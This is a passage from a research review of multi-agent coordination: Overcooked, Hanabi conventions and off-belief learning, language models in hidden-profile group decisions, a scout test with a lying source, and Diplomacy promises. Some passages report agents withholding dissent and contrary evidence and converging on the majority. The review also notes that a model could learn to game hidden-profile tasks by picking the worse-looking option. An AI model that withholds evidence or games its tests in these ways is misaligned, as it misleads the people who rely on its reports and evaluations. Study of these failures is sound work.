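This looks like adaptation to a partner, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. The imitators behaved erratically, so an agent that practised with one met a wider variety of situations. That alone might have made it more robust, even if the imitator had not resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues doubted this, partly because of a test with a planning program that recalculated the best joint plan after every move. Such a program does not depend on having met a situation before, yet it also did badly with the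 human stand-in, apparently because it planned as if its partner would move perfectly. The researchers could run the planner in only two of the five kitchens.

### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative explanation directly in *OvercookedV2*. They studied zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a partner never met in training, without practicing together first. An easy way to measure it is cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together.

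They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten by self-play with different starting states. Ten times during training, the researchers let the agents in the second group play with each other and saved every tenth state of those games. Later practice episodes started from states chosen at random from the saved ones. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself, so it could not learn other agents' habits by training with them. It only became familiar with the situations those habits create.

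| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself | Ordinary self-play: with others | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, agents did as well with strangers as with themselves even after ordinary self-play, so cross-play there doesn't measure understanding. In Forced Coordination, varied starting states almost eliminated the gap between the two scores. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures came largely from unfamiliar states, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Their evidence is weaker for the last two problem kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination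 Ring. Scores with strangers more than doubled in both, but about 40% of the gap remained in Counter Circuit and 60% in Coordination Ring. The saved states also came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the tests, and people may create situations that none of those agents would.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent called CoMeDi with 25 human players in Coordination Ring and found that the players followed several different conventions. It attributes CoMeDi's success partly to having discovered more than one of these conventions in training, and partly to coping better when people departed from them.

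Even in a fully visible kitchen, an agent may need to work out what its partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds tomatoes to Overcooked and describes a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. The AI partner had trained by fictitious co-play, in which an agent practises with many self-play agents and earlier versions of them. Although it could see every tomato the person picked up, it did not infer a preference and added onions to the tomato soups, which made them worthless.

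### What the redesigned kitchen adds

In the original Overcooked, both cooks have the same information, so they never have to inform each other. OvercookedV2 limits how far each cook can see and adds several recipes. A sign shows which dish to make, and in the new layouts only one cook may be able to read it. The game can also place the cooks at random, which makes a memorised routine less useful.

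Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of layout around this difference in knowledge. In the first, the informed cook can press a button that shows its partner the recipe, but doing so loses points. The second has no such button, but both cooks get a signal when they have delivered the right dish, so they can work out a code as they play. In the third, the informed cook can only start cooking, and its partner has to infer the recipe from the ingredients in the pot.

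Self-play agents learned to avoid the penalty for using the button by signalling in ways that carried no penalty, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. In the simpler button layout they averaged 154 points with themselves and −55 with strangers, who often delivered the wrong dish repeatedly or stopped working altogether. Varied starts raised the score with strangers only to −17. Varied starts helped much more in the simpler layout of the third kind, where scores with strangers rose from 36 to 112, but self-play pairs there still averaged about 170. None of the four training methods closed the gap between scores with themselves and with strangers in all the layouts. Fictitious co-play came closest in the simpler button layout, averaging 64 points with itself and 46 with strangers, partly because its agents played poorly with everyone.

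### One Hanabi hint, read in two steps

In Hanabi, two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card it places, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in one teammate's hand. The team has eight hint tokens, uses one for every hint and recovers one by discarding a card or completing a stack. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit.

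Suppose two players, Row and Column, have just started a game and the table is empty. Column points to one of Row's cards and says "green". Taken literally, this means that the card is green and Row's other cards are not. If Row sees no green cards in Column's hand, that card is equally likely to be any of the ten green cards. Only a 1 can go on an empty table, and three of the ten are 1s, so playing the card would fail 70% of the time.

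Second, Row asks why Column, who can see the card's number, used a scarce hint on it. Suppose Column is nine times as likely to say "green" when the card is playable as when it is not. The odds that it is playable then rise from 3 to 7 to 27 to 7, or a probability of about 79%. If both players follow a rule that a colour hint means "play this card", Row can be certain the card is playable. If Column gives hints at random, the probability stays at 30%. The same hint can therefore justify different actions, depending on how Row believes Column chooses hints.

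Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how much players rely on this second step in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. For every card played, they calculated the exact chance of failure from the literal hints and the visible cards, then compared the average with the actual failure rate. When one strong type of agent played a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the literal chance of failure averaged 41.1%, but only 0.8% of these plays failed. The hints must have carried more than their literal content. A partner who simply prefers to point out playable cards would produce a similar difference, so the extra information does not require an elaborate code.

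### Private codes and how to avoid them

A new partner might guess that a colour hint means "play this card", but other conventions are impossible to guess. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), one player hints "blue" to make the other play the leftmost card. This works well for two copies of one agent. But nothing in the game favours "blue" over "red", or the leftmost card over the rightmost, so the convention depends on chance events early in training, and another training run will probably produce a different one.

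Agents can score far lower with partners they did not train with. In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), agents trained with a self-play method called SAD averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method.

One remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the colours for one of the two players in each practice game, so the pair cannot give "blue" a private meaning. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained this way, such as its Rank Bot, tend to use number hints to mean "play". Other-Play agents do well with each other because they tend to end up with the same convention, but they do badly with Color Bot, another agent trained for the study, which mainly uses colour hints.

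Off-belief learning instead changes how an agent interprets the past. The method starts from a base policy, usually one that acts at random. Before each move, the agent estimates which cards it may hold as if the base policy had chosen all the past actions. It then picks the action with the best expected result, assuming that everyone will follow the new policy from now on. In symbols, the value of an action *a* is

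*Q*(*a*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *B*<sub>0</sub>(*h*) · *V*<sub>1</sub>(*a*, *h*)

where *h* runs over the possible hands. *B*<sub>0</sub>(*h*) is the probability of a hand if the base policy had produced the history of the game, and *V*<sub>1</sub>(*a*, *h*) is the expected score if the agent takes action *a* and everyone then follows the new policy.

A random player is as likely to say "green" about a 5 as about a 1, so a Row trained this way keeps its estimate at 30% and does not play the card. It can still give useful hints, because it expects Column to use the facts they reveal well. Hu and colleagues prove that a given base policy leads to a single solution once the designer has fixed how much randomness the new policy retains. Separate training runs should therefore learn to play the same way.

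A guessing game illustrates this. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal too, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob earns the pair 10 points by naming the right animal and loses them 10 by naming the wrong one. Pairs trained by self-play learn to signal the animal with the lamp and earn 10. When separately trained agents are paired, however, their signals have opposite meanings half the time and the pair loses 10, so these pairings average about 0. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and earn 5 with any partner trained the same way.

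Repeating the procedure reintroduces inference in a controlled way. The level 2 agent uses level 1 as its base policy. Since level 1 agents tend to share facts about useful cards, level 2 treats a hint about a card as evidence that the card is useful. Each later level uses the previous one as its base policy.

| Method | With itself | With separately trained agents | With Color Bot | With an imitator of human players |
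|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Hu and colleagues took the SAD agents from earlier work that used a different network design, so the SAD row is only roughly comparable with the others. Off-belief learning depends on players taking turns, and in a game of simultaneous moves it could settle on any of several equilibria, as self-play does. Its agents also do not revise their conventions during a game to suit a new partner, although people often do.

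### How much of the Hanabi score depends on inference?

The level 1 agent scores almost 21 out of 25 without inferring why its partner gave a hint, so a good Hanabi score is weak evidence that an agent can infer intentions from actions. At level 4, such inference adds about three points. The level 1 agent still needs understanding in a broader sense, because it has to predict how its partner will use a hint.

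Fukushima and Puphal found that people rely on inference more than these agents do. They compared 425 games from an online Hanabi site with games by off-belief agents up to level 5. Human plays failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted, while plays by level 5 agents failed 22 percentage points less often. But the people scored an average of 18.5 per game and the agents 24.2, so heavier use of conventions does not necessarily mean better play.

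The largest difference comes from a convention that players call the finesse, in which a player hints about one card to get the partner to play a different one. When people played an unmarked card straight after a colour hint about another card, the literal chance of failure was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. Level 5 agents almost never made such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that agents trained with off-belief learning may be unable to express such hints, because they treat a hint as information about the card it marks. The people had an advantage because their online community publishes and teaches its conventions. Their games show what people can do with shared training, but give little evidence of how well two strangers would interpret each other's actions.

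The study also shows that an ablation can understate how much agents depend on information if it leaves them another way to use it. When the researchers stopped level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell by only about 2 points, because the agents often played the card a turn later. When the researchers barred them from playing any card they knew only by its colour, the score fell by almost 6 points.

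### Language models at the same games

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models, most of them current in 2025, play Hanabi in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Each model played 40 games. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally averaged more than 13 points, while other models averaged less than 10. The best reached about 15 to 18, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people and more than 23 for the best specialised programs.

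Even the best of these models scored lower than the level 1 off-belief agent, which infers nothing from its partner's choices. The comparison is rough, because that agent played only two-player games and the researchers scored lost games differently. But it suggests that the models' main weakness may have been something more basic than reading intentions, such as keeping track of the cards. Consistent with this, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini gained 2.7 points on average when the prompt listed what each card could still be and added strategic advice. Nearly all the models without extended reasoning did worse with the longer prompt.

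Results also depend heavily on the test procedure. In two-player games, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored about 6 points in an earlier benchmark but 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a simple prompt.

Unlike the SAD agents' scores, the language models' scores did not collapse with unfamiliar partners. When Ramesh and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in one team, the team's score was between the scores each model achieved with copies of itself. The models had not trained together at Hanabi, so they had no private conventions that a new partner would fail to understand.

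Training can improve a model's predictions of its partner. *ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, that write out their reasoning before they act. The method condenses one copy's reasoning into ten vectors, which are lists of numbers taken from inside the network, and trains the other copy to produce similar vectors from its own view of the game. During play, the agent first generates ten such vectors, then uses them to reason and choose an action. The training rewards only the match between the vectors, not the game score.

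| Qwen3-8B agent | Average Overcooked score in three kitchens |
|---|---|
| Without extra training | 94.7 |
| Told to think about its partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Trained with ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
| Given its partner's actual intention and next action | 117.7 |

Accurate prediction adds an estimated 23 points in these kitchens, as the last row shows. ToM2Vec achieved about half of that gain. It also raised the model's Hanabi score by 2.4 points, to 11.3 out of 25. With GPT-5.4 as the partner, the average Overcooked gain was 17.3 points. The agent had not played with GPT-5.4 in training, so a private code between two copies of Qwen could not have produced that gain.

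Two of the three kitchens in this test were Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, where Gessler and colleagues had found no gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. The findings are compatible because trained self-play agents have a settled routine for sharing the work in those kitchens. Two untrained language models, however, may both go to fetch the same dish, so each can benefit from predicting the other's actions, even when its partner is a copy of itself.

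Some partners state only part of what they want. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, designed the Instruction Inference task around such requests. A simulated person wants to reach a gem behind locked doors, and an agent helps by fetching keys. In one scenario the person walks up to a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" To reach the gem beyond it, the person must also get through a yellow door. An agent that works out the goal brings both keys instead of only the red one requested.

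Eight of the task's 20 scenarios contain clear instructions, six contain incomplete ones and six contain ambiguous ones. Saad and colleagues scored the agent's grasp of the person's intention separately from the quality of its actions and plans. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as 52 human participants when the models' prompts included seven examples of the required reasoning. The participants had seen only two solved problems, so the comparison favoured the models. The simulated person follows a script, so the task cannot test whether an agent would adjust to a partner who reacts to its mistakes.

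### Knowing what a partner thinks and acting on it

Psychologists often test theory of mind with stories. In one such story, somebody moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the subject has to say where the owner will look for it. Language models can take the same tests in writing. Success shows literal theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about what others believe and want. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own actions to a partner. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this difference the "literal–functional gap".

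There are reasons to expect a gap between performance on story tests and in games. The question in a story test identifies the one belief that matters. In a game, the agent has to notice that its partner's belief matters, keep track of it over many turns and use it to choose a good move. Saad and colleagues also cite work in which trivial changes of wording made older models fail story tests. This suggests the models had recognised a familiar puzzle, though people sometimes fail altered versions too.

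In *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), models played five-player games of Hanabi. The model giving a hint wrote down its reason, and the model receiving it wrote down what it took the reason to be. A third model judged how well the two statements matched. Across 14 models, game scores correlated strongly with accuracy at interpreting hints (*r* = 0.76) and less strongly with accuracy at predicting how a partner would interpret the model's own hint (*r* = 0.58).

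Yet models that interpreted hints equally well could play very differently. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B both scored 82 out of 100 for interpretation, but their game scores were 7 and 23 out of 100. The Llama teams' games were also shorter, averaging 17 rounds compared with 24, possibly because they often lost all their lives early. If so, the Llama model may have understood the hints but taken careless risks. The strong correlation is also ambiguous, because a generally more capable model is likely to do better on both measures.

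Experiments that change one of the two abilities are more informative. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some runs, each agent first had to write down what it expected the others to do. This sometimes helped the stronger models, but the weaker ones often predicted wrongly and coordinated worse as a result. All the models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by 2026. Saad and colleagues cite a similar result from a shared task with human partners, where theory of mind improved understanding but not the team's overall performance.

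In ToM2Vec, by contrast, the training that improved play also made the model better at answering direct questions about its partner's beliefs, desires and next actions. This suggests that the two abilities can have a common basis, at least when a model learns to predict its partner during the task. Sivakumaran and colleagues got much smaller gains in Overcooked by prompting the model to think about its partner, which fits Kostka and Chudziak's finding that an added prediction step does not reliably help.

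The functional ability can also exist without the literal one. A level 4 off-belief agent has no language for answering questions about beliefs, yet it averages 23.76 points with partners it has never met. It learned in training how to interpret a partner's actions, which counts as understanding in the broad sense used by Dafoe and colleagues. This understanding is narrower than a person's, because the agent's way of interpreting a new partner stays fixed after training, even when that partner's play repeatedly shows that the interpretation is wrong.

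## Sharing and weighing private information in hidden-profile tasks

Hanabi players may give only a few hints, so they have to infer a lot from each one. Members of most teams can tell each other anything, and they have no reason to lie if they share a goal. Yet groups of people and of language models still often make the wrong decision when their members together hold all the facts they need.

### A speaker that knows and a listener that can move

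The simplest environment that requires communication is Speaker-Listener. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) uses it to test a new training method. Two agents share a flat world with three landmarks of different colours, one of which is the target. The speaker knows the target's colour and can send a signal at every time step. The listener can see the landmarks and move, but doesn't know which one is the target. Both receive a higher reward the closer the listener gets to the target.

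The speaker only has to pass on the one thing it observes. Yet after 25,000 training episodes, five standard learning algorithms got the listener to the target in only 14–32% of episodes. If each landmark is equally likely to be the target, a listener that always went to the red landmark would reach the target in 33% of episodes.

With these algorithms, each agent learned independently. Early in training the speaker's signals are random, so the listener does best by ignoring them and moving to the middle of the three landmarks. The signals then have no effect on the reward, so the speaker cannot discover which ones would help, and the pair is stuck in a bad equilibrium. OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017) describes an attempt to force the listener to take the signals into account, which failed because the speaker still had no way to learn what to say.

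Lowe and colleagues' solution, MADDPG, changes how agents learn from their rewards. Many algorithms train a critic alongside each policy, a second network that estimates how much return an action will bring. If the speaker's critic sees only the speaker's own observation and signal, a correct signal looks bad whenever the listener happens to walk the wrong way. MADDPG gives each critic the observations and actions of all the agents. For agent *i* it estimates

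*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*N*</sub>)

where *x* contains everyone's observations and *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*N*</sub> are everyone's actions. The critic can then separate the effect of the signal from the effect of the listener's movement. The agents need the critics only during training, and afterwards each acts on its own observations. With this method the listener reached the target in 84% of episodes.

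The problem grows with the number of agents. Lowe and colleagues analyse a game in which untrained agents choose between two actions and earn a reward only if all of them pick the right one. The chance that a single trial moves their policies in the right direction halves with each additional agent.

Communication is crucial in Speaker-Listener but requires little skill. The speaker has a single fact, which is always worth sending, and the listener knows what it is missing. In a committee, each member has many facts and may not know which of them the others already know.

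### Hidden profiles in human groups

Psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, in which each member's own information favours the wrong option and only the combined information favours the right one. The example below adapts a three-person example from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). All the facts in it are equally convincing.

| | Facts for option A | Facts for option B |
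|---|---|---|
| Known to everyone | 4 | 1 |
| Known only to the first member | 0 | 2 |
| Known only to the second member | 0 | 2 |
| Known only to the third member | 0 | 2 |
| What each member sees | 4 | 3 |
| What the group knows | 4 | 7 |

Each member sees four facts for A and three for B, so all three prefer A. If they exchange only their opinions, they will agree on A. But if the first member mentions both of its private facts, the other two see five facts for B and four for A, and B wins the vote. One member who brings up the facts against its own preference is therefore enough to change the group's choice, even without complete disclosure.

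Stasser and Titus identified two reasons why this may not happen. The first is statistical. If each member has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 78% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact that only one knows. The second is that people tend to remember and mention facts that support what they already prefer.

In one experiment, students met in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member read the complete descriptions, 83% of the groups chose the candidate with the most good points. Only 18% did when each member got part of the information, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the others might know different things. Discussion did not help the students with partial information, of whom 21–25% preferred the best candidate beforehand and 17–20% afterwards. The seven partial-information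 groups that chose him each happened to include at least two members who had favoured him from the start.

Later studies found the same weakness. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 of these studies, in which hidden-profile groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information.

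People can also misjudge facts they have all heard. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) played recorded descriptions of four would-be flatmates to individual listeners, without any group discussion. When nothing was repeated, listeners rated the best candidate about 60 out of 100 and a weaker one 46. When the recording repeated the weaker candidate's good points and the better one's bad points, listeners rated the two about equally. Listeners who had been told to ignore repetitions rated the weaker candidate higher, by 60 to 55. In a second experiment, the better candidate was still rated higher, but repetition raised the weaker one's rating by about 11 points. Facts that everyone knows are likely to come up more than once in a discussion, so repetition alone may give them extra weight.

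### Anthropic's groups of four

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports results for Anthropic's own models on tasks of this kind. Four copies of a model discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates, investments or properties, and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5, the most capable model tested, gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than choosing by coin toss.

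A single agent that had all the facts chose the right job candidate almost every time. This comparison makes the task a good test of communication, because it rules out the model's poor judgment of candidates as the main reason for a group's weak score. Nearly all of the shortfall, about 15 percentage points for Mythos 5 and more than 60 for the others, must come from dividing the facts among several agents.

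Because the shared facts always favor the wrong option, an agent could still do well without communicating by always choosing the option that looks worse. A model new to such tasks has no reason to do this, but one trained on thousands of them could learn to. A designer could prevent this by including episodes in which the shared facts favor the right option.

The ceiling also does not show whether communication failed because the agents kept decisive facts to themselves or because they gave too little weight to the facts they heard.

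### Do agents fail to share facts or to use them?

Experiments in the HiddenBench benchmark separate these two explanations. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) assembled 65 hidden-profile tasks, 57 of which GPT-4.1 wrote. They kept a generated task only if agents with all the facts solved it at least 80% of the time and agents with partial facts, before any discussion, solved it at most 20% of the time.

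In one of the tasks, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. Everyone knows that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the bridge to West City and the tunnel to East Town look better. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Each fact seems minor on its own, but the first two together rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

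Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Li and colleagues also tested 24 groups of four people on three of the tasks.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The model reasoned better than the people when it had all the facts, but gained less from discussion.

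To find out where the discussions went wrong, the researchers changed how the agents talked on 18 of the tasks. In one condition, a secretary ended each round by summarising what the agents had disclosed so far. In another, for two rounds before anyone voted, each agent had to state one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. In a third, every agent's first message automatically included everything it knew.

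| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Facts and objections first | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Full disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude from the last row that agents can use facts once they have them, and fail mainly because they don't share them. This fits GPT-4.1 well but Gemini less well, because a secretary can summarise only what somebody has already mentioned. Unless the summaries also prompted agents to share new facts, Gemini's agents must often have been told the decisive facts without using them.

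The set-up also made sharing harder than necessary. Agents were told to keep each message to one or two sentences and were not warned that others might have different information, a warning Stasser and Titus gave their students. But explicitly telling GPT-4.1 to share everything raised its accuracy on three tasks only from about 23% to 47%, so the missing warning explains only part of the failure.

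More discussion does not reliably help either, and *Consilience* (2026) makes the same point about group reasoning in general. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 11% after five rounds of discussion, 23% after 15 and 13% after 20, though the drop may be due to chance. Larger groups gained less. Discussion added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, but groups of different sizes worked on different tasks.

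In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude almost the opposite, that agents exchange information well but fail to combine it. In their tasks, between two and 100 agents each hold part of a data set and must compute something about the whole, such as its largest number or its sorted order. Three open-weight models from 2025 averaged success rates of 36.9%, 16.9% and 8.2%. The agents sent plenty of messages and often organised themselves sensibly. For example, when they were looking for the largest number, nearly all of them reported to a single agent.

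Their classification of failures only partly supports this. In 29% of the runs they examined, agents had received all the data and miscalculated, in one case answering 619 instead of 620. The categories overlap, but the most common failure, found in 37% of the runs, was that agents submitted answers before they had heard from enough others. One had contacted only 28 of 100. HiddenBench groups similarly settle on an option before the decisive facts come out. Liu and colleagues also point out that many answers were nearly right, but missing a little data can produce a near miss as easily as bad arithmetic can.

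A single agent given all the data also scores lower in Silo-Bench than in the hidden-profile tests. With two agents' worth of data, one copy of GPT-OSS-120B solved 97% of the easiest tasks and 80% of the hardest, while pairs solved 82% and 41%. With 50 agents' worth, the single agent solved only 33% and 27%, and groups of 50 solved 18% and 0%. At that scale, however, the model often failed at the computation itself, even when it had all the data.

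Most of the disagreement arises because the two benchmarks make different things difficult. A Silo-Bench agent knows that the others hold the rest of the data and that the answer depends on all of it, so it does not have to judge what is worth sharing, and the hard part is the computation. A HiddenBench agent has at most about a dozen facts to combine, but it has no indication of which ones its partners don't already know.

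A third explanation is that agents notice the right answer and keep quiet about it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group in which most agents start out wrong. When an agent disagrees with the majority it sees, it publicly states the majority's answer with probability *c*. If it does so, it also comes to hold that answer privately with probability *a*. If it states its own view instead, the disagreement may lead it to reconsider, and γ measures how much more often such reconsideration corrects an error than creates one. While agents with the right answer are rare, their number changes in each round by a factor of

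1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

The right answer can spread only if (1 − *c*)γ is greater than *ca*, that is, if *c*, how often agents hide their disagreement, is below γ/(γ + *a*). With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, this limit is about 55%. If *a* falls to 0.2, the limit rises to 75%.

To estimate these quantities, the researchers tested nine models on a hidden-profile task, asking each agent for its answer in the discussion and again in a separate query, where they told it nobody would see the reply. Groups gained less from discussion the further their rate of withholding rose above the limit, and an instruction to value cohesion made them withhold more. Making agents always go along with the majority removed nearly all the gain. Requiring them to state their private answers in the discussion helped only GPT-4o-mini; the other three models in that experiment already gave the same answers in public and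 in private.

Extended reasoning made the groups worse at correcting themselves. Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning models were more likely to privately adopt the majority's answer. The models also disclosed evidence for their own answer and withheld evidence against it, as Stasser and Titus's students apparently did. Switching reasoning off in the same model increased the gain from discussion. In these experiments, an agent could show the others only a recommendation and at most one private clue per round, so reasoning may do less harm where agents can argue at length.

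The studies also reach different conclusions about whether better models will solve the problem. Anthropic found that group accuracy rose with the general ability of its models, while Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when given all the facts predicted how well it did in a group. Anthropic's models are newer, but they come from one company, and only Mythos 5 scored above 36%.

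### Four scouts, one of them lying

In the hidden-profile tasks, everything an agent reports is true. Anthropic's companion test adds a source that lies. A listener makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information comes from four scripted scouts, which report on overlapping parts of the world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a scout may be unreliable.

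Suppose traffic moves at 50 km/h on the northern route and 60 km/h on the southern route. Two honest scouts report 50 for the northern route and the liar reports 110. The average is 70, so a listener that trusts everyone goes north and loses time. A listener that notices two scouts contradicting the third can discard the odd report, go south and distrust that scout from then on. If only one honest scout had covered the northern route, the listener would have known that somebody was wrong but not who.

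Anthropic compared its models with two fixed rules. One averages all the reports, however often they conflict. The other is designed to detect the lying scout, and discards its reports once they have contradicted those of two other scouts. Newer models came closer to the second rule. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time no matter how often the scout lied, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, a smaller and cheaper line, fell to 62% as the scout lied more often.

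This tests understanding as much as communication, because the listener has to work out what kind of source each scout is. The listener doesn't need to work out why a scout would lie, since a lying scout, unlike a player who lies to win, has no goals. A lying scout also doesn't adapt when the listener stops believing it.

### Why no fixed level of trust solves both tests

In both tests, one speaker may contradict an apparent consensus. That speaker is right in the hidden-profile task, where the group fails if it gives the new fact too little weight, but is lying in the scout test, where the listener fails if it gives the report too much. Anthropic therefore argues that making a model more trusting or more sceptical across the board would fix one failure but worsen the other.

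Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to argue against the others. On three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, because the dissent broke up premature agreement, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the same tasks fell from 89% to 31%.

An agent can do well in both tests if it doubts reports that contradict other agents' facts but accepts new facts that contradict only the group's conclusion. The liar's claim that traffic moves at 110 km/h contradicts what other scouts say about the same road. The news that a dam is about to open is consistent with everyone's facts but contradicts the conclusion the group has drawn from them. Mythos 5 did well in both tests.

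Distrust probably does not explain most of the hidden-profile failures either. When Li and colleagues forced agents to disclose everything, accuracy rose above 90%, so those agents readily believed each other's facts. The older models failed mainly because the facts never came up or got lost in the discussion, and making such agents more trusting would not help much.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) uses signal detection theory to distinguish good judgement from general scepticism. The theory measures how well someone tells two things apart separately from how readily they say yes. Suppose one agent accepts 80% of valid corrections and 50% of false ones, while another accepts 50% and 20%. The second agent is more sceptical of all corrections, but it is no better at telling valid ones from false ones. A test containing only false corrections would still rank it first, because it accepts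 fewer of them.

Sceptical models can also waste effort. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model decides three times whether to rely on a fallible partner, check its work or help it. The prompt states how the partner behaves and what each action costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made all three choices correctly in 96.9% of the scenarios, and six other models did so in 57–82%. In 32 scenarios, it was best to decide whether to replace part of a partner's work without checking first. Claude Sonnet 5 checked first in 29 of them. In one case, six of the seven models chose a test that cost 0.30 and saved 0.046 on average.

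Anthropic's Sonnet models believed a liar too often, but Claude Sonnet 5 checked its partners too much in Chu and Huang's scenarios. The instructions probably explain part of the difference, because Chu and Huang tell the model that its partner can fail, while Anthropic's listener has to consider that possibility unprompted. Anthropic writes that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but that the models are not disposed to act on this without a prompt.

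## Unenforced messages and promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players whose interests only partly align and who can't get far without help from their rivals. They may promise each other anything, but their messages are cheap talk, and nothing obliges them to keep their word.

Each player leads a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of them with supply centres. A power starts with three or four centres and can keep one army or fleet for each centre it holds. A player who controls 18 centres wins, though the survivors can agree to a draw. On each turn the players talk in private, usually in pairs, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once.

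Diplomacy involves no luck. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across the sea. Every unit has a strength of 1 and each support adds 1, so an unsupported attacker cannot dislodge a defender. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* points out that a power often needs an ally's support to overcome an opponent.

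### When to believe a promise of support

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) describes an exchange in which England offers to support a German fleet's attack on Sweden. Suppose Russia has a fleet in Sweden, Germany has one in the neighbouring strait of Skagerrak, and England, which is at war with Russia, has one in Norway. England writes, "Attack Sweden and I will support you." The attack succeeds by 2 to 1 if England gives that support and fails otherwise.

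If England has no other units nearby, Germany can believe the offer, because England gains nothing by breaking the promise and keeping it removes a Russian fleet from England's border. The message therefore passes both of Farrell and Rabin's tests.

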